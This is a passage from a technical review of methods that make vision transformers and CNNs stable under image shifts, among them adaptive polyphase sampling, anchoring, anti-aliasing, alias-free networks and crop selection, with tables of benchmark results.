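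| 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0 | 1,1,1,0,1,1,1,0 | 1,1,1,1 | 1,0,1,0 | 1,1,1,1 |

An ordinary layer keeps the first grid both times, so its average rises from 0.5 to 1. With APS, the average is 1 both times.

This works for any signal because a norm does not depend on the order of the samples. A cyclic shift only rearranges the list of norms, and the largest still belongs to the same samples. *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification* (2025) gives this proof and requires the length of the signal to be a multiple of the stride. If a signal has length seven and the stride is 2, one grid has four samples and the other has three, and a cyclic shift mixes them. Images 224 pixels wide meet the condition at all five strides of a ResNet-50.

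The selected samples can come out shifted by an amount that depends on which grid was chosen. A follow-up, *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021), notes that APS is therefore not shift-equivariant in the usual sense. This doesn't affect a classifier that averages its last feature map, but a segmentation network has to store which grid it used to put its output back in the right place.

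Chaman and Dokmanic trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted pictures and tested it with random cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels. APS raised its consistency from 80.39% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%. On CIFAR-10, networks with APS were perfectly consistent even before training. The consistency comes from the design, so it does not depend on the test pictures resembling the training pictures. A ResNet-18 without APS that was trained on shifted pictures was 97.84% consistent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but 84.94% consistent on the same pictures turned upside down. A ResNet-18 with APS stayed at 100%, although it labeled only about 45% of the upside-down pictures correctly.

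The argument fails if two grids with different samples have the same norm. With the signal 3, 0, 4, 5 and a stride of 2, one grid holds 3 and 4 and the other holds 0 and 5, so both norms are 5. A program that breaks ties by choosing the first grid keeps 3 and 4. After a cyclic shift to the left, the signal is 0, 4, 5, 3, and the same program keeps 0 and 5, so the average of the kept samples changes from 3.5 to 2.5.

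Exact ties are rare in photographs. In two versions of the ImageNet network that also blurred their maps, ties affected 2 and 10 of the 50,000 test pictures. Chaman and Dokmanic suggest breaking ties by adding a second kind of norm to the score. In the example, the sums of the absolute values are 7 and 5, so adding each sum to its score would break the tie.

The method can use any score that stays the same when the samples are cyclically shifted, not just a norm. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) trains a small network to compute the score, along with the rest of the model.

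### From pixels to patches

A patch embedding is a convolution with a large stride, so APS applies to it directly, but the amount of computation is a problem. APS computes a layer's output at every position before discarding most of it. In a ViT-B/16, that means computing 768 numbers from 768 pixel values at each of 50,176 positions, which takes about 30 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 17 billion for the rest of the network.

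Ding and colleagues avoid this with polyphase anchoring, an algorithm that scores pixels instead of tokens. For each of the 256 possible grids, it computes the norm of the pixels that would lie in the top left corners of the patches. It then shifts the image cyclically so that the set of pixels with the largest norm lies in those corners. The model then applies the ordinary patch embedding. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues stay closer to APS and score the tokens.

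The two rules can choose different grids for the same picture. The following table shows both rules applied to the signal 0,0,1,1,2,0,0,0 from the earlier patch example, with patches of four places and the weights 1,2,3,4.

| Grid offset | Tokens | Sum of squared tokens | First value of each patch | Sum of squared first values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 and 2 | 53 | 0 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 and 0 | 169 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
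| 2 | 9 and 0 | 81 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 and 4 | 41 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Scoring the tokens selects the grid at offset 1, with tokens 13 and 0. Scoring the first values selects the grid at offset 0, with tokens 7 and 2. If the signal moves one place to the left, the first rule selects offset 0, with tokens 13 and 0, and the second selects offset 3, with tokens 2 and 7. Under either rule, the transformer receives the same tokens as before, though their order may be cyclically shifted. The rule only has to select the same grid relative to the image after a shift, even if that grid divides the image poorly.

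The same method applies to window attention, where it chooses how to group tokens into windows instead of pixels into patches. The program shifts the tokens so that the strongest grid lines up with the corners of the windows, then computes attention as usual. Scoring the grids after attention, as APS would, requires the full attention computation that windows are meant to avoid.

Positional encoding still breaks equivariance, even when the patches are right. Ding and colleagues replace it with a depthwise convolution, which slides a small filter over the grid of tokens separately for each entry of the token vectors. This gives each token information about how its neighbours are arranged. The filter wraps around at the edges, so it treats tokens at the border like any others.

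### Why the average loss and the worst case differ so much

Ding and colleagues trained two plain ViTs and Twins on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They trained each model once in its original form and once with anchoring and the new positional encoding, keeping all other settings the same. In the table, random shifts are up to 15 pixels, and the last column gives accuracy under the worst of 30 shifts in that range. All figures are percentages.

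| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy, random shift | Accuracy, worst of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 75.52 | 86.61 | 74.98 | 53.80 |
| ViT-S, anchored | 76.37 | 100 | 76.37 | 76.20 |
| ViT-B | 73.85 | 85.60 | 73.01 | 53.20 |
| ViT-B, anchored | 74.62 | 100 | 74.62 | 74.20 |
| Twins-B | 80.57 | 91.25 | 79.90 | 62.40 |
| Twins-B, anchored | 80.59 | 100 | 80.59 | 80.78 |

A random shift lowers the original ViT-S's accuracy by only half a point, even though it changes more than 13% of the predicted labels. As in the earlier crop-shift tests, newly correct predictions largely offset newly wrong ones. Searching for the worst shift removes this offset, and accuracy falls by almost 22 points for ViT-S and 18 for Twins.

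Ding and colleagues mainly searched for the one shift that did the most damage to a whole batch of 64 pictures. This can give a higher accuracy than searching for each picture separately, which matters when comparing their results with other work. Suppose picture A fails only when it moves 3 pixels and picture B only when it moves 7. No single shift makes both fail, so searching over the pair gives 50% accuracy, while separate searches give 0%. With batches of 64, ViT-S fell only to about 69%. The table shows the results with one picture per batch, which matches the definition of worst-case accuracy used here. Ding and colleagues ran that version on only 2,000 pictures, so its figures have a standard error of about one point, which explains how the anchored Twins could appear slightly more accurate in the worst case than on unshifted pictures.

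The anchored networks lose nothing in either test because all cyclic shifts of a picture give them equivalent tokens. Their slightly higher accuracy on unaltered pictures could come from either the patch grid or the positional encoding, since the comparison changes both.

### Swin, SwinV2, CvT and MViTv2

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to four transformers that reduce their resolution in stages and so have more grids to align. They redesigned four modules. Tokenisation selects the patch grid with the highest token score. Window attention selects the grouping of tokens by the average norm in each window. Patch merging computes the merged tokens at every position and then applies APS. Relative positional encoding counts offsets around a circle, as explained earlier.

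The table gives their ImageNet results in percent. Each cell lists the ordinary network first and the adaptive version second. Consistency here is measured between two random shifts of the same picture.

| Model | Consistency, cyclic shifts | Consistency, crop shifts | Accuracy, cyclic set-up | Accuracy, crop set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 86.68 / 99.98 | 92.41 / 93.24 | 78.50 / 79.35 | 81.18 / 81.60 |
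| SwinV2-T | 87.68 / 99.98 | 93.24 / 94.04 | 78.95 / 79.91 | 81.76 / 82.10 |
| CvT-13 | 86.87 / 100 | 92.80 / 93.41 | 77.01 / 77.05 | 81.59 / 81.48 |
| MViTv2-T | 90.03 / 100 | 93.88 / 94.08 | 77.36 / 77.46 | 82.21 / 82.40 |

Under cyclic shifts, the adaptive versions come within 0.02% of the perfect consistency that the theory predicts. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to rounding errors and ties. Under crop shifts, Swin-T's rate of changed labels falls by 0.83 points, from 7.6% to 6.8%, so about eight in nine of the changes remain. MViTv2's consistency improves by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance because the researchers trained each network once.

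The cyclic and crop columns come from separately trained networks. For the cyclic test, the networks were trained with mirroring as the only augmentation, so their training pictures were not shifted or resized. For the crop test, they were trained with each model's usual augmentation, which includes random shifts and small rotations. The ordinary Swin-T's jump from 86.68% to 92.41% therefore reflects different training as well as a different kind of shift, and does not show that crop shifts are easier.

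The difference in training may also explain a contrast with CIFAR-10, where Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained all networks without shifts and the adaptive modules raised Swin-T's consistency under ordinary shifts from 86.35% to 96.00%. If a network already tolerates most shifts because of its training, redesigning the grid can improve its consistency less. The two datasets also differ in other ways, since the CIFAR-10 pictures are very smooth after enlargement from 32 to 224 pixels and the experimenters filled their exposed edges with zeros.

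Training on shifted images by itself raised Swin-T from 82.7% to 94.3% under cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10. It scored 94.7% when the test images were also turned upside down, whereas the ResNet-18 trained on shifted images lost 13 points in the same kind of test. One Swin and one ResNet are too few to establish a difference between the families, but the result suggests that invariance learned from examples sometimes generalizes further than the CNN experiments indicate.

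### How much of the problem is the patch embedding?

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues tested which module matters most by replacing the adaptive Swin-T's modules with their ordinary versions, one at a time, and training each resulting model on CIFAR-10.

| Version of Swin-T | Accuracy | Consistency, cyclic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All modules adaptive | 93.39% | 100% |
| Ordinary tokenisation | 93.66% | 96.29% |
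| Ordinary windows | 93.24% | 95.62% |
| Ordinary patch merging | 91.67% | 94.62% |
| Ordinary Swin-T | 90.15% | 83.30% |

The patch grid causes the smallest of the three losses, fixed windows cause a somewhat larger one, and fixed merging causes the largest. The three losses add up to 13.5 points, but the ordinary Swin-T is 16.7 points below the adaptive one, so the modules' combined effect is somewhat larger than the sum of their separate effects.

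This ranking probably understates the effect of tokenisation. Enlarging a CIFAR picture from 32 to 224 pixels makes each original pixel about seven pixels wide, so a 4-pixel Swin patch covers less than one original pixel and contains hardly any detail for a shift to rearrange. Merging and windows work at coarser scales, where the picture still has content. The balance must be different in a plain ViT/16, which has no windows or merging and downsamples in a single 16-pixel step rather than over several stages as Swin does.

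### Adding convolutions to a transformer

A less drastic remedy would be to add convolutions to the transformer in the hope that it gains their stability. CvT's designers took this approach and, according to Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, claimed that the model brings the shift, scale and distortion invariance of CNNs to the ViT.

The measurements do not support the claim. In the ImageNet comparison above, CvT-13 and Swin-T were nearly equally consistent under cyclic shifts, at 86.87% and 86.68%, and CvT-13 led by 0.4 points under crop shifts. On CIFAR-10, CvT-13 was less consistent than Swin-T, at 75.80% compared with 83.30%, and on CIFAR-100 it trailed by 15 points. CvT-13 is at a disadvantage because it has 20 million parameters to Swin-T's 28 million, but that hardly explains a 15-point gap.

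CvT reduces resolution with convolutions, which have the same weakness as in any CNN. Ding and colleagues make the same point about other transformers with convolutional parts. Twins and MaxViT both encode position with depthwise convolution, but they keep windows and strided convolutions that depend on alignment. CoAtNet combines convolution with relative attention in a way that preserves shifts only if every token attends to every other, so it loses this property when it restricts attention to save computation.

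In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry tested whether hybrids hold up better than a plain ViT in the worst case. They compared ViT-B with Swin-T, CvT-13 and XCiT-Small, a transformer with a few convolutions at the start and more in every block. With crop shifts of up to 6 pixels, ViT-B lost the most accuracy. With shifts of at most one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, it did better than all three. The networks were trained differently, and the results are available only as curves, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the convolutions. It does show that whether these hybrids do better than ViT-B can change with the size and type of the shift.

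### Where the guarantee ends

When a 224-pixel-wide crop window for an anchored ViT/16 moves one pixel to the right, one column of pixels leaves at the left border and a new column enters at the right border, 224 pixels away. Because 224 is a multiple of 16, both columns belong to the same 16 of the 256 grids. In each of these 16 grids, 14 of the 196 pixels change, and the norms of the other 240 grids stay the same.

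If the same grid is chosen as before, the shift has little immediate effect. The patch embedding gives 182 of the 196 tokens exactly the same values, and the other 14 patches, at the border, each change in one of their 16 columns. If a different grid is chosen, nearly all tokens change. That could happen easily, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar and the 256 norms can be close together. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

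Even when the grid choice is stable, the output is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Attention mixes the 14 changed tokens into all the others from the first layer on. In networks with several stages, the changed values also affect the scores used to select later grids. Chaman and Dokmanic describe a similar process in CNNs, where differences at the border spread from layer to layer until they cover the whole feature map. In their CIFAR-10 tests with random crops and ordinary zero padding, APS raised a ResNet-50's consistency from 90.42% to 95.21%, compared with the 100% it reached under cyclic shifts.

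A half-pixel shift produces values between the original ones, which none of the original grids contains. The candidate grids have therefore changed, so selecting the largest cannot recover the old samples. In Michaeli and Soudry's test, XCiT-Small with APS kept only 94.0% of its predicted labels under half-pixel cyclic shifts.

These methods cannot undo a rotation, because they choose a single offset for the whole picture or the whole map. Ding and colleagues tested anchoring under random affine transformations, which include rotation, scaling and shearing. Anchoring left the accuracy of ViT-S almost unchanged at just under 70% and raised that of ViT-B by two or three points.

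### What it costs

The adaptive modules add no parameters, but scoring the grids takes time. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues report how many images per second each network can process.

| Model | Ordinary | Adaptive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 704 | 633 | 10% |
| SwinV2-T | 471 | 405 | 14% |
| CvT-13 | 536 | 492 | 8% |
| MViTv2-T | 440 | 352 | 20% |

The paper reports a 10.69% loss of speed for CvT-13, but the speeds it lists give a loss of 8.1%. Tokenisation slows down most, from 8 to 36 milliseconds for a batch of 128 images, because it works at full resolution. Memory use during training rises by 5 to 16%.

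A trained network also needs further training when these modules replace its own. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues inserted them into a CvT-13 already trained on CIFAR-10, consistency rose from 76.54% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 90.12% to 57.4% because the network had not been trained on the tokens that the new rule selected. Accuracy reached 91.72% after ten more epochs of training and 92.35% after twenty, compared with 93.87% for a network trained with the modules from the start.

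This CvT-13 was trained without shifted images. An encoder such as DINOv2 is trained on random crops, which place images at many offsets, so selecting one of those offsets might hurt its performance much less. Testing that would need little more than a cyclic shift before the encoder and a way to handle its absolute positional encoding.

### Later work

Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 comparison is the best independent check on ImageNet. They trained XCiT with and without APS. Each cell gives the ordinary network's result first and the APS version's second. The worst case covers cyclic shifts of up to 6 whole pixels in each direction.

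| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 / 68.4 | 83.7 / 100 | 50.9 / 68.4 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 / 81.3 | 91.4 / 100 | 70.9 / 81.3 |

The guarantee holds, and worst-case accuracy exactly equals accuracy on unmodified images. However, accuracy on unmodified images fell by 2.0 and 0.7 points, whereas the 2023 studies mostly found small gains. Training XCiT-Small with APS also took 98 hours instead of 69, and it used smaller batches because APS needed more memory.

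Other groups have applied the method in specialised fields, where wrapping a signal around its edges may be less artificial than in photographs. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to networks that compute with complex numbers. *Towards Foundation Models for Cryo-ET Subtomogram Analysis* (2025) uses it in a transformer for small three-dimensional electron microscopy images, choosing the grid by a learned score. The latter's proof again relies on circular padding, so the limitation at the borders remains.

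In 2026, Ercan tested averaging over several patch grids. This method works with an already trained network and needs no score that could flip at a border, but each grid requires a full pass through the network. With DINOv3 on street scenes, four passes took 4.2 times as long as one. Sixteen passes took almost 17 times as long as one and improved the overlap score by only 0.05 points over four passes.

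Averaging over four patch-grid offsets does not make a network invariant to single-pixel shifts. With 16-pixel patches and offsets of 0 and 8 pixels in each direction, the set of grids lines up with the image in the same way only after a shift by a multiple of 8 pixels. Exact invariance to all whole-pixel cyclic shifts would require averaging over all 256 grids, with one pass for each, whereas anchoring needs one pass in total.

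*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) rebuilds the patch embedding and the attention, rather than selecting a grid, so that they respond predictably to every transformation in a chosen group. This kind of design can address transformations that no choice of grid offset can undo. For crop shifts, where new content enters the picture, the published ImageNet gains from adaptive grids still come from the four small transformers of 2023, and the largest is 0.83 points.

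## Do anti-aliasing and consistent cropping help against real camera shifts?

Anti-aliasing and consistent cropping both help against crop shifts of a few pixels, apparently more than adaptive grids do. In a CNN redesigned to avoid aliasing, 2.7% of images change label under at least one one-pixel crop shift, compared with 10.2% for ConvNeXt-T, the ordinary CNN it is based on. Giving DINOv2 a consistently chosen part of the picture lowers its rate from 6.6% to 1.3%. But anti-aliasing guarantees invariance only to cyclic shifts, and the guarantee for consistent cropping covers only whole-pixel shifts, while a moving camera rarely produces either.

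### Blurring before each stride

In 2019, Zhang proposed adding a blur to every CNN layer that discards positions. The layer computes its map at every position, blurs it, and then keeps every second value. In the max-pooling example from earlier, the full map is 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1. A blur with the weights 1,2,1, divided by 4, turns it into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. The layer now keeps either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or four values of 0.75, depending on where sampling starts. Both sets average 0.75, whereas the averages without the blur were 0.5 and 1.

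This blur removes the component that alternates from place to place, because the centre weight of 2 cancels the two neighbouring weights of 1. The two sets of samples still differ because the blurred map contains an oscillation with a period of exactly four places, the limit for a stride of 2. The next nonlinear step can then produce different averages, as in the earlier blurred-signal example.

The table shows how the blur with weights 1,4,6,4,1 changed ImageNet results. Each cell gives the percentage without the blur, then with it. Consistency here means agreement between the network's predictions for two randomly shifted crops of the same picture.

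| Network | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59 / 72.33 | 88.52 / 90.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.74 / 71.38 | 85.11 / 88.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16 / 77.04 | 89.20 / 91.31 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 / 77.92 | 89.81 / 91.74 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88 / 72.50 | 86.50 / 87.79 |

For ResNet-50, the blur prevents about one in five label changes. Doubling the number of layers helps less, since the ordinary ResNet-101 is only 0.6 points more consistent than the ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy also rose in every network, which surprised Zhang because a blur discards detail. Some aliasing remains even before the first nonlinear step, because the first strided convolution of each ResNet has no blur. Adding one would have meant running that layer at every pixel of the full-size picture, which would have taken too much computation.

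Networks do not learn this remedy through training alone. When Zhang trained the five blur weights of a VGG network along with the rest of the network on CIFAR-10, accuracy held but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The network could evidently classify images just as accurately with a sharper filter.

The blur also helps with rotation. On short artificial clips where a picture rotates slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-50 changed its label between neighbouring frames 6.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ResNet-50 with blur. On clips with shifts, adding blur lowered the rate from 4.9% to 3.8%.

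### Smoothing a transformer's attention

*Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2021) applied low-pass filters to transformers. Its module puts an attention layer's output tokens back into their two-dimensional grid and smooths the grid with a small filter. The network builds this filter for each image by mixing eight fixed filters. The smoothed tokens are then normalised again and combined with the unsmoothed tokens from the layer's shortcut connection.

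Adding the anti-aliasing module to the early layers raised Swin-T's ImageNet accuracy from 81.2% to 82.0% and DeiT-S's from 79.8% to 80.7%, but Swin-T processed about 5% fewer images per second. Error on corrupted images also fell slightly. Qian and colleagues did not measure how often a shift changes the predicted label, so their results don't show whether the module makes predictions more stable when the camera moves.

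There is also a theoretical reason to expect limited benefits, because the module smooths tokens that the patch grid has already sampled. In the max-pooling example, blurring after the stride would leave the averages at 0.5 and 1, since smoothing a list doesn't change its mean. Once aliasing has turned fine detail into a coarse pattern, a later filter cannot separate it from coarse patterns that were in the original image.

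Qian and colleagues also found that smoothing right after the patch embedding lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points, and smoothing after Swin's patch merging lowered it by 1.7. They conclude that merging in transformers needs no anti-aliasing. But they placed the filter after the merging step, whereas Zhang places it before discarding samples, so the experiment doesn't test Zhang's remedy.

### Nonlinear steps without aliasing

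Strides and nonlinear steps both cause aliasing, and blurring before a stride reduces only the first kind. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) rebuilt ConvNeXt to remove both. Before each later stride, the network converts the feature map to frequencies, sets those too high for the new grid to zero, and converts it back. This removes the unwanted detail completely, while a small blur leaves some of it.

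For the nonlinear steps, they use polynomials. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency,

$$\cos^2(\omega t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\omega t),$$

and in general a polynomial of degree $d$ raises the highest frequency in a map by at most a factor of $d$. The layer can make room for these new frequencies in advance. It interpolates the map onto a finer grid, applies the polynomial, removes everything above the original frequency limit and returns to the original grid.

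The finer grid needs only $(d+1)/2$ times as many points along each axis. Let $B$ be the highest frequency that the original grid can represent. The finer grid then has a sampling rate of $(d+1)B$, and the highest new frequency, $dB$, appears on it as

$$(d+1)B - dB = B.$$

Frequencies that the finer grid cannot represent therefore appear at $B$ or above, where the filter removes them. This does not work for the usual nonlinear steps. Setting negative values to zero, for example, creates a kink in the signal. The kink contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite grid can represent them all.

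Michaeli and colleagues replace GELU, ConvNeXt's usual smooth activation function, with degree-2 polynomials that have trainable coefficients and initially approximate GELU. For the reason given earlier, they also divide the values at all positions in a layer by a common spread, which slightly lowers accuracy. With these changes, the network is provably invariant to cyclic shifts by any distance, including fractions of a pixel, if the shifted picture comes from ideal interpolation.

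Crop shifts violate this condition, but the network still handles them well. In the 2024 tests by Shifman and Weiss, its consistency under one-pixel crop shifts was 99.05%, compared with 96.10% for ConvNeXt-T. At least one shift of up to nine pixels changed its predicted label for 12.3% of images, compared with 24.8% for ConvNeXt-T. A plausible explanation is that a new column of pixels changes the smooth maps only a little, while an adaptive grid can switch abruptly to different samples.

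The gain in stability came with lower accuracy in this test, 74.91% compared with 78.29%. Shifman and Weiss measured both accuracies with a linear classifier on top of the network's vectors. Elsewhere they list 82.11% for the alias-free CNN, a figure they copied rather than measured, so how much accuracy is lost is uncertain.

### A vision transformer without aliasing

The Alias-Free ViT of Michaeli and Soudry (2025) applies this approach to transformers. It starts from XCiT, a hybrid that turns pixels into tokens through several small convolutions instead of one 16-pixel step. In the Alias-Free ViT, each of these convolutions moves one position at a time, and a frequency filter removes the finest detail before the feature map shrinks. Because the map shrinks gradually, the network can convert fine texture into coarser features before the filter removes it. The network has no positional encoding,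 and its filters wrap around at the edges.

The attention layers need a different solution, since ordinary attention fails under shifts by part of a token. XCiT uses cross-covariance attention, which compares channels instead of tokens. Write the queries, keys and values as matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with one row per token and one column per channel. A column is then a small map of one feature across the picture. Cross-covariance attention computes

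$$V\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat K^\top \hat Q}{\tau}\right),$$

where the hats mean that each column has been scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is a learned constant. The product $\hat K^\top \hat Q$ is a table with one entry for every pair of channels. In ordinary attention, the table has one entry for every pair of tokens.

Michaeli and Soudry prove that such a table does not change when the picture shifts cyclically. They give the proof for keys and values, and it applies equally to keys and queries. Take one column $k$ of $K$ and one column $v$ of $V$, and let $k_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ be the strengths and phases of their waves at frequency $\omega$. By Parseval's theorem, their product is

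$$\sum_n k[n]\,v[n] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\omega k_\omega\,\overline{v_\omega},$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the phase. A shift by $\delta$, whole or fractional, multiplies both $k_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ by the same phase factor $e^{i\omega\delta}$. The two factors cancel:

$$k_\omega e^{i\omega\delta}\;\overline{v_\omega e^{i\omega\delta}} = k_\omega\,\overline{v_\omega}\;e^{i\omega\delta}e^{-i\omega\delta} = k_\omega\,\overline{v_\omega}.$$

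For example, let both columns be 1, 0, −1, 0, the samples of a wave at four tokens. Their dot product is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A shift by half a token changes both columns to about 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, but their dot product is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the entry in the table stays the same even though the value at every token has changed.

Because the table stays the same, the network can apply any function to it, including the softmax that causes trouble in ordinary attention. Each output column is then a weighted sum of the columns of $V$. The weights do not change and the columns of $V$ move with the picture, so the output moves too. At the end, a class token collects information through the same kind of attention and stays invariant. With the class token, the small model reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for averaging the tokens.

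Using polynomials for all the nonlinear steps lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, XCiT-Nano, from 70.4% to 65.8%, so Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU and applied the same interpolation and filtering around it. GELU creates frequencies too high for any finite grid to represent, so a little aliasing remains and the invariance is only approximate.

### Accuracy, stability and training time

The table compares three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet under cyclic shifts. Each worst-case result covers 169 shifts (13 × 13), up to 6 pixels in each direction on the whole-pixel grid and up to 3 pixels on the half-pixel grid.

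| Measure | Ordinary | With APS | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole pixels | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Consistency, half pixels | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel grid | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel grid | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Training time on eight GPUs | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

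The alias-free version loses 0.7 points of accuracy under the worst half-pixel shift, while the ordinary network loses 10.7 and the APS version 3.1. The half-pixel grid is also an easy test for APS. A network with APS gives the same output for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 shifts amount to only four different cases, with or without a half-pixel offset along each axis. A grid of sixths of a pixel would have 36 cases. Michaeli and Soudry therefore expect the APS version to lose more accuracy under shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

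The main drawback is that the alias-free network takes seven times as long to train as the ordinary one. This is mostly because it repeatedly converts between feature maps and frequencies, which current GPUs handle inefficiently. It has no more parameters than the ordinary network.

Results on smaller datasets are mixed, although built-in invariance should be most useful when training examples are scarce. After pre-training on ImageNet, the alias-free XCiT-Small did 0.2 to 0.4 points better than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars. When Michaeli and Soudry trained both models from scratch on the same datasets, the alias-free one did 0.7 to 1.9 points worse on all three. Its consistency stayed above 99% in both cases.

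### Crop shifts and sub-pixel shifts

The alias-free XCiT-Small had the highest worst-case accuracy in both of Michaeli and Soudry's non-cyclic tests described earlier, one with crop shifts and one with bilinear sub-pixel shifts. It beat the ordinary and APS versions, Swin-T, CvT-13 and a plain ViT-B. As with the alias-free CNN, the benefit extended beyond the cyclic shifts that the theory covers.

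Shift distance may explain why the plain ViT-B did worst under crop shifts but beat the unmodified hybrids under sub-pixel shifts. A one-pixel shift is a sixteenth of a patch's width for a ViT with 16-pixel patches, but a quarter of the width of Swin's initial patches. A six-pixel shift is more than a third of the width of a 16-pixel patch. Model size may also matter, since ViT-B has 86 million parameters and the hybrids have 20 to 28 million.

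Michaeli and Soudry write in their abstract that ViTs are "more sensitive to minor image translations than standard convnets". Their test cannot support this claim because it includes no CNN. The comparisons described earlier do not support it as a general rule either, because DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L kept their labels about equally often.

### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss's method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, changes the input image and leaves the network as it is. It computes a score for every possible square crop of a given size within the picture, keeps only crops that score higher than their eight neighbours, and passes only the best of these to the classifier.

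The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop. If the camera moves one pixel and the best crop is still in view, that crop contains the same pixels and keeps its score, whatever new pixels appear at the border of the picture. In APS, by contrast, the new pixels enter the norms of some of the candidate grids. If the cropping method picks the same crop again, the classifier receives exactly the same input, so strides, patch grids and positional encodings make no difference, and the method works for both CNNs and transformers.

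The score doesn't have to locate the object. The simpler of the two versions multiplies the pixels by fixed random weights, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by a constant. The resulting score is arbitrary, but it is always the same for a given crop.

The guarantee follows from counting crops. A picture $n$ pixels wide has $m = n-k+1$ positions along each axis for a crop $k$ pixels wide. With shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels in each direction, the shifted pictures together contain $(m+2\Delta)^2$ different crops, and every shifted picture contains the central $(m-2\Delta)^2$ of them. If the highest score falls among these shared crops, the method chooses the same crop every time. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere, the probability of this is

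$$\left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For 140-pixel crops of a 224-pixel picture, $m$ is 85. Worst-case stability under a one-pixel shift should therefore be at least $(83/87)^2$, or 91.0%, for any classifier. It can be higher because a classifier often gives two different crops the same label. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the bound falls to 42.3%.

The table gives results for the random score in percent. Each cell shows the result for the model alone, then with crop selection. The last column uses the strict nearest-neighbour test.

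| Model | Accuracy | Label, worst case, 1 pixel | Label, worst case, 9 pixels | Neighbour, worst case, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11 / 82.66 | 93.45 / 98.68 | 84.16 / 89.88 | 62.42 / 94.73 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 / 67.77 | 85.37 / 97.91 | 65.25 / 83.75 | 57.01 / 95.15 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 / 78.10 | 94.35 / 98.28 | 85.65 / 86.20 | 65.58 / 94.48 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29 / 73.31 | 89.79 / 97.70 | 75.18 / 82.63 | 59.16 / 93.47 |
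| Alias-free CNN, no crop selection | 74.91 | 97.28 | 87.67 | 89.77 |

Crop selection helps most in the nearest-neighbour test, because identical pixels produce an identical vector. The gains for labels vary widely under nine-pixel shifts, and ConvNeXt-L barely improves. When the chosen crop changes, the new one can be anywhere in the picture, so shifting the image by a few pixels can move the crop by 50.

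DINOv2 with crop selection is more stable and more accurate than the alias-free CNN, but it was also trained on far more images. ConvNeXt-T is a closer comparison. With crop selection, it reaches 97.70% stability and 73.31% accuracy at one pixel, nearly the same as the alias-free CNN's 97.28% and 74.91%. At nine pixels, the alias-free CNN is five points more stable. So for this architecture, redesigning the network works about as well as cropping for the smallest shifts and better for larger ones, but cropping needs no training. Scoring all 7,225 crops takes roughly 425 million multiplications, a small fraction of what a ViT-B/16 needs for one image.

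The method can also handle cyclic shifts by letting crops wrap around the edge. Every shifted version of a picture then contains the same set of crops, so the label never changes. On the full ImageNet validation set, DINOv2's accuracy was 83.8% with the random score, compared with 84.1% without crop selection.

### When the crop misses the object

A 140 by 140 pixel crop covers only 39% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. If the crop shows grass and misses the bird, the classifier will give the same wrong label after every shift, which counts as a success under worst-case stability.

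The accuracy figures limit how often this can matter. DINOv2 loses 1.45 points and OpenCLIP 1.56, but the two ConvNeXts lose about 5. Shifman and Weiss describe a drop of about 1%, which fits DINOv2 but not the CNNs. Differences in training could explain the gap between the models, since DINOv2 and OpenCLIP learned from much larger and more varied datasets and may cope better with partial views. The gap is therefore not good evidence that transformers in general handle crops better.

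For DINOv2, it's unclear whether crop selection improves worst-case accuracy, which is the share of pictures labelled correctly under every shift. If the stability and accuracy figures cover the same pictures, worst-case accuracy under one-pixel shifts is between 77.6% and 84.1% without crop selection and between 81.3% and 82.7% with it. Crop selection does make DINOv2's labels more stable, but worst-case accuracy could rise by up to 5.1 points or fall by up to 2.8.

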